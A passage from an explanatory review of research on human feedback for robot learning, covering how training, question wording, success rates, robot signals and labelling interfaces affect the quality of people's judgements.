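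Teaching people a rule worked about as well as showing them the numbers when they judged the same game. But the researchers also asked the trained groups directly which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, so the lesson was not the only difference. People taught the regret rule mostly agreed with it (6.3 on a seven-point scale). Those taught the partial return rule were less convinced (4.2) but followed it anyway.

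### When the lesson does not carry over

In practice, people would have to learn a rule on one task and use it on another. To test whether they can, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people on the van task, then had them judge a task with different scores, in which a spaceship flies past asteroids to Earth. The table shows that the lesson in partial return carried over but the lesson in regret did not.

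The researchers attribute this to fatigue. After judging, people who had learned regret reported more difficulty focusing than those who had learned partial return, and felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). Each group had only ten people, but both differences were significant. Even so, the average answer about focusing was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), which doesn't suggest exhaustion. It seems more likely that the calculation itself was too hard. You can find the score so far by adding up what happens in the clip, but to find the best possible final score you also have to plan the best route across an unfamiliar map, and knowing the rule doesn't help with that.

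Regret also left less room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with it 72.9% of the time. In all four comparisons, people who received no help agreed with regret more often than with partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. A developer whose software assumes partial return could therefore get much of the benefit of training people by switching the software to regret instead. However, regret is harder to compute, because the software has to estimate the best possible future from every situation.

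Better agreement did not always produce a better reward function. In the original game, people who learned partial return followed it much more closely than the control group, but the software often failed to learn good behaviour from their labels. The researchers traced this at least partly to the choice of clips. If both clips last three steps, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both totals by 6, so the labels can't rule out that change. With the change, a move that should lose one point would gain one, and the van would do best to drive around forever. The labels can rule it out only if one clip ends early, and the researchers had included too few suitable pairs. When they added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels, the results improved.

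The opposite happened with regret in the spaceship game. Training did not bring people's labels closer to the rule, yet the software learned near-optimal behaviour from them more often. The training may have improved the labels that mattered most, or the difference may be due to chance, since so few people took part.

These experiments also excluded many people for failing a test of whether they had understood the game or for preferring a clip that ended in the worst possible way. In the rewording experiment, 33 of 60 people failed, although all of them had just taken a lesson in the game and practised driving the van. In the first experiment with taught rules, nine of the 19 people in the control group failed, as did nine of the 19 who learned partial return, but only one of the 11 who learned regret. Working out the best possible final score may have helped people to understand the game,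 whether or not it helped them to use the rule.

### Changing the question instead

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people. It moved people towards partial return by about ten percentage points, which was significant but less than training achieved. It had no significant effect on agreement with regret. The software learned better reward functions after either rewording. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, new questions again had small effects, and one shifted people towards a rule the researchers had not intended. A developer would need to test a question on people before relying on it.

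The timing of a question can also affect the answers. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot carried crates around them. People gave a thumbs up or down to whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance". Among those prompted after every third delivery, 93% of answers were positive, compared with 78% among those who could open the form whenever they liked. The voluntary answers were also a better guide to how safe people said they had felt. The researchers point out that the robot always stopped before it hit anyone, so its distance was technically sufficient even when it came uncomfortably close. A person could therefore correctly give a thumbs up without telling the robot about their discomfort.

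### What "people must learn first" can mean

Requiring judges to have a general background in robotics or AI does not seem sensible, because the evidence on whether it helps is weak either way. The training that worked was much narrower. People practised the exact kind of answer they would have to give in the software, and saw the right answer after each attempt or beside their own. A robot's maker could include such an exercise in the first hour with a new robot, using tasks for which it knows the ideal scores.

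Whether a family needs this exercise depends on the kind of feedback they have to give the robot. The novices with the robot arm had to score every small movement, including a hidden penalty for moving too far, and before training their rewards were often too poor for the arm to learn the task. They could probably have judged whether the arm had reached the target without any training, but with only that feedback, the software would have needed many more attempts to work out which movements led to success.

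When software assumes that people judge clips by regret, teaching them that rule is not enough, because they also have to know what could still happen after a clip ends. People could learn this in the delivery game because they had driven the van themselves, and it always went where they steered it. A family can't be sure that its robot will put down every mug it picks up, and none of these experiments taught people what a real robot can and cannot do.

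## Whether showing people the robot's abilities improves their feedback

A robot's maker could teach a family about their robot by showing them what it does. Anyone who has the robot can run it and count how often it drops a mug, whereas the exercise Sun and colleagues used to teach scoring works only if someone already knows the ideal scores. The table lists what a judge could see before or during training and, for each one, a false belief about the mug robot that it might correct.

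| What the judge sees | False belief it could correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits, in writing | The gripper can feel a mug slipping | How often the limit matters |
| Unselected runs of the current policy | The robot hardly ever drops a mug | What it could learn with more practice |
| A success rate | The risky way of placing a mug usually works | How it fails, and at what cost |
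| Descriptions or videos of failures | A failed attempt does no damage | How common failures are |
| The robot's intended next action | The arm is heading for the wrong shelf | Whether it can carry out the action |
| The robot's uncertainty | It has already learned where the hand-painted mugs go | Whether what it has learned is right |

A list of the robot's limits is the easiest of these to provide. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends telling judges about limits that are not obvious, such as a vehicle's inability to turn sharply, but cautions that judges may lack the technical knowledge to understand them. For example, a family may read that the gripper has no force sensor without realising that the gripper could crush a paper cup.

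### How people read success rates and failures

Developers usually summarise a robot's ability as a success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes a task. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested how people without robotics training interpret this figure. Robot foundation models are general-purpose models that can attempt many household tasks on request, including ones they have never tried. The researchers took 16 tasks, such as stacking cups and pushing down a toaster lever, from published evaluations of three of these models on real robot arms. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed a check on whether they had read the information.

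For each task, people saw a still picture of the robot and up to four pieces of written information: the robot's estimated success rate and most likely failure on that task, and its success rate and a typical failure on a similar task. They rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed before watching a video of one attempt. The study therefore tested whether written descriptions of failures help people predict whether the robot will succeed, but didn't test whether videos of failures do.

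Only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved people's predictions. People who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done better. Someone who predicted success whenever the rate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time. The scoring probably explains part of the gap. The researchers asked people how much they agreed with a statement of confidence, rather than for a yes-or-no prediction. They counted agreement as predicting success and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure. Someone who read "70%" and answered "neutral" was therefore counted as predicting failure, even though they had not done so.

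People valued the success rate on a similar task at least as highly as the estimate (84% agreed that it was useful, against 79%), but it did not significantly improve their predictions. This may be because the robot often performed differently on the two tasks. For eight of the 16 tasks, it succeeded more than half the time on one task of the pair and less than half the time on the other. One model put a can of soup in the refrigerator in four attempts out of five, but a bottle of tea in only one out of five. Three members of the laboratory had picked the most similar task in each case, so a family would probably not have chosen better. In four of the eight mismatches, different models also performed the two tasks, although the text called both "the robot".

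Descriptions of failures made people feel better informed, though less so than success rates did. They did not significantly improve predictions, which is unsurprising, because a person can know how a robot fails without knowing how often. The descriptions might be more useful to a judge, who could watch for the moment when the robot's grip usually slips, but the study did not collect feedback for training.

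Sheidlower and colleagues also saw a possible sign of overconfidence. When people were most confident of success, the estimated success rate they had read averaged only about 76%. But only one of the 16 tasks had a rate above 80%, so this average could not have been much higher. A more serious problem is that many of the rates came from five attempts. If a robot succeeds in four of five attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 99%, which a reader would not guess from "4/5 times, or 80%".

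The researchers presented the rates measured in the evaluations as the robot's own estimates. A real robot would have to estimate its chances on a new task, and would sometimes be badly wrong.

### People pursue what the display measures

An earlier experiment did collect evaluative feedback. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train a program to play Tetris, a game in which the player fits falling pieces into rows to clear them. People pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones, as often as they liked over seven days. Using TAMER, the program learned to predict their approval.

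One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar graph of how many lines the program had cleared in each game so far. The third saw a graph of the program's uncertainty about each move, which the software calculated from how unfamiliar the board was:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3.$$

Here $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the program has received feedback. If the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the uncertainty is 2.6. Once the person presses a key, the current board counts as a board with feedback, so the distances become 0, 2 and 3, and the uncertainty drops to 1.05. It drops by the same amount if the person presses the wrong key.

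| Display | People | Feedback, compared with no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both displays drew significantly more feedback, but the program that received the most feedback played worst. Li and colleagues explain this with the management saying "you get what you measure". They argue that people who saw the program's score tried to raise it, and people who saw its uncertainty tried to lower it, whether or not that helped the program play. As evidence, they report that the uncertainty group spread its feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, where feedback was unlikely to help. Within that group, people who gave more focused feedback trained programs that played better.

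According to the paper's abstract, the performance display improved the program, but neither display made a statistically significant difference to how well the program played (p = 0.267 for performance and p = 0.24 for uncertainty, each compared with no display). The explanation may therefore account for a difference that arose by chance. The increase in feedback is better established, and is a reason to choose carefully what a display counts. If a screen shows a family how many mugs have reached the shelf, they may start to approve of anything that raises the number and overlook the plates the robot knocks on the way.

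### Signalling the next action

A robot can also reveal what it has learned by showing what it expects to happen next. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, where people taught by demonstration rather than by giving evaluative feedback. Online, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects close to the bins belonged in the nearest one, and objects further out belonged in the bin with the same shape. In one version, when the person picked up an object, the learner moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go. The person's choice then showed whether the learner was right.

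The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner. Some learners started out strongly inclined to put everything in the nearest bin. When a signal showed people this, they gave more examples of the shape rule and the learner sorted better. Other learners had no information about shape, so they could never learn that rule. With the signal, people judged more accurately how little these learners understood, but they had first given even more examples of the rule, and the learner sorted worse than without the signal. Everyone taught without the signal first, so practice may have contributed to the improvements, although they had all completed a practice task beforehand.

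The second case may matter more for judges. A family that keeps marking the robot down for something the robot cannot sense is wasting its labels and might do better to ask for a different camera.

The signal was harder to understand on a real robot. Huang and colleagues had 17 students teach a PR2, a two-armed robot, which turned its head towards the bin it predicted. Nobody explained the gaze to the students, and only nine understood it. Some of the others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding. The signal improved teaching only among those nine. The comparison is with each person's own earlier results without the signal, so it allows for the possibility that the nine were better teachers to begin with. Almost nobody noticed that the robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less confident.

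Thomaz and Breazeal, two of the researchers who built the simulated kitchen robot Sophie, found in 2008 that when a learner looked towards what it was about to act on, people gave more informative rewards and it learned faster (cited by Huang and colleagues). Hiranaka and colleagues' system marks the robot's proposed movement with a dot on the camera image, which is less ambiguous than a turn of the head.

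Dallas and colleagues warn that teachers may overestimate what a robot knows if such signals are not connected to what it has learned.

### Naming what the robot is unsure of

A robot can put its uncertainty into words instead of leaving people to interpret its movements. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a system that looks for gaps in people's demonstrations. If people always keep a mug upright but carry it past a laptop at very different distances, the demonstrations cannot show whether they do not care about the laptop or were not thinking about it. The system therefore produces a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations.

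In a test with a real arm, twelve people again gave demonstrations, this time by guiding the arm by hand. They knew the mug should stay upright and low over the table, away from people and electronics. Each person taught the arm in three ways: without guidance, after watching it perform what it had learned so far once, and after reading a sentence that named the neglected goal. The researchers made sure the sentence always named the right goal.

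The learned behaviour improved by 0.021 after the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the run. Watching the run was no better than having no guidance (p = 0.966), and people who watched it often misidentified what the robot had got wrong.

Much of the explanation's advantage came from how the software weighted the demonstrations. It relied on the new ones for the goal named in the explanation, which people were now attending to, and on the old ones for the other goals. Without this weighting, the loss after an explanation was 0.017, about the same as for the other two methods. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three methods, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation still changed people's behavior. Most reported concentrating on the goal it named, and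 their demonstrations varied more on the other goals.

This study is the most direct evidence against relying on a single run to inform people. One run of a robot carrying a mug contains several possible faults, and a viewer has to work out which matters. But the study tested how well people correct a robot by hand. Someone who only has to choose the better of two clips may not need to identify the fault so precisely. Five participants preferred the run, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred the run said it was easier to make a small change to an existing movement.

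### Pointing judges to details

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) watched 12 people compare clips of a simulated arm moving cans, and asked them how they had decided. One participant treated knocking a can over as a serious fault because he assumed that the arm could not pick it up afterwards. After he saw the arm push a can down and grasp it, he gave collisions less importance. If a judge learns something like this about the robot in the middle of a session, the labels before and after it will follow different standards.

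The researchers then built an interface to help judges settle on their criteria earlier. It starts with clips that differ widely, so that judges see the range of the robot's behaviour before they have to compare similar clips. Buttons let them jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can. Charts show each clip's most unusual feature, which can be something the video doesn't show, such as contact force. The interface also occasionally repeats a pair of clips, and suggests a rest if the judge answers differently.

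Forty-two people each labelled 105 pairs. Half of the people used this interface and half used a plain one. On ten repeated pairs, people with the new interface gave the same answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. If we ignore ties and assume that every label had the same chance of error, about 6% of labels went against the judge's own view with the new interface, compared with 12% with the plain one. People with the new interface spent longer labelling, at 31 minutes instead of 23. They did not feel significantly more confident, and they did not find the work more demanding.

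These judgements were evaluative feedback, but Lyu and colleagues did not train a robot on them, and a judge can give the same wrong label each time. If the chart highlights path length both times a pair appears, it will push the judge towards the same answer, even if the judge cares little about path length. The suggestions to rest may also have had some effect, because the study tested all the interface's features together. Every clip showed a successful attempt, so judges could learn how the robot moves but not how often it fails.

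### Calibrating and steering

Showing people runs of the robot can correct their beliefs about its abilities, but it can also distort them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* calls it calibration when the runs represent how the robot behaves, and manipulation when someone selects them to push labels towards a preferred outcome, for instance by hiding failures. It recommends choosing runs at random from the current policy.

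By this definition, the paper's driving videos are closer to steering people, because they gave two groups opposite impressions before both groups judged the same clips. The videos changed people's preferences but did not necessarily make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

Randomly selected attempts can also give a judge a false impression. Suppose the mug robot's risky way of placing a mug works 40% of the time, and that a judge should prefer it only if it works more than half the time. If the judge watches five random attempts, there is a 32% chance that at least three succeed and the risky way looks like the better choice. With 25 attempts, the chance of a misleading majority is still 15%. Showing each judge different attempts would help keep them from all forming the same false impression.

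Random runs are also a poor way to learn about rare failures. If the robot breaks a mug once in 50 attempts, five random runs will show no breakage 90% of the time. A maker could reasonably add a video of a breakage if it also states how rarely this happens, because the video alone could give the family a much worse opinion of the robot than it deserves.

### Showing the current policy before each round

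Any description of a robot's abilities soon becomes outdated as the robot learns. The same paper therefore recommends that, before each round of labelling, the software run the current policy and show judges a representative sample of the runs. This adds only one step to ordinary training and lets judges see how their last labels changed the robot's behaviour. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how machines learn from feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback has improved a policy.

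Ordinary preference learning already shows people the current policy to some extent, since the clips come from it. But the clips may be only a second or two long, and the software may pick them because the answers would be informative, not because the behaviour is typical. Judges also have to start answering before they have seen many clips.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compared videos of a robot's attempts over several rounds, and for some tasks they wrote their own criteria first. As the robot got better at folding, they paid less attention to the overall quality of the fold and more to wrinkles and alignment. They may have been adjusting to what the robot could now do, or simply criticising whatever was still wrong. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 people taught a puzzle to a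 virtual robot, which filled in the puzzle grid after every fifth round to show what it had learned so far. The three groups in the study received different advice about their teaching, so comparing them does not show what effect these demonstrations had.

No published study seems to have trained a robot using the recommended loop and compared it with one trained the same way without the extra step. Such a study would have to give both groups of judges the same clips to label, and measure both what they believed about the robot and how well it performed after training. Otherwise, the robot might perform better only because the judges who watched the extra runs paid more attention.

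*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk et al., 2026) describes a planned study that will address part of this question. Carers of older adults will teach a pair of robot arms household tasks over several visits and watch the arms replay what they have learned. The researchers will compare how well people think the robot performs with its actual performance. But the carers will give demonstrations, and both groups in the study will see the replays, so the results will not show whether watching a robot makes people better judges of it.
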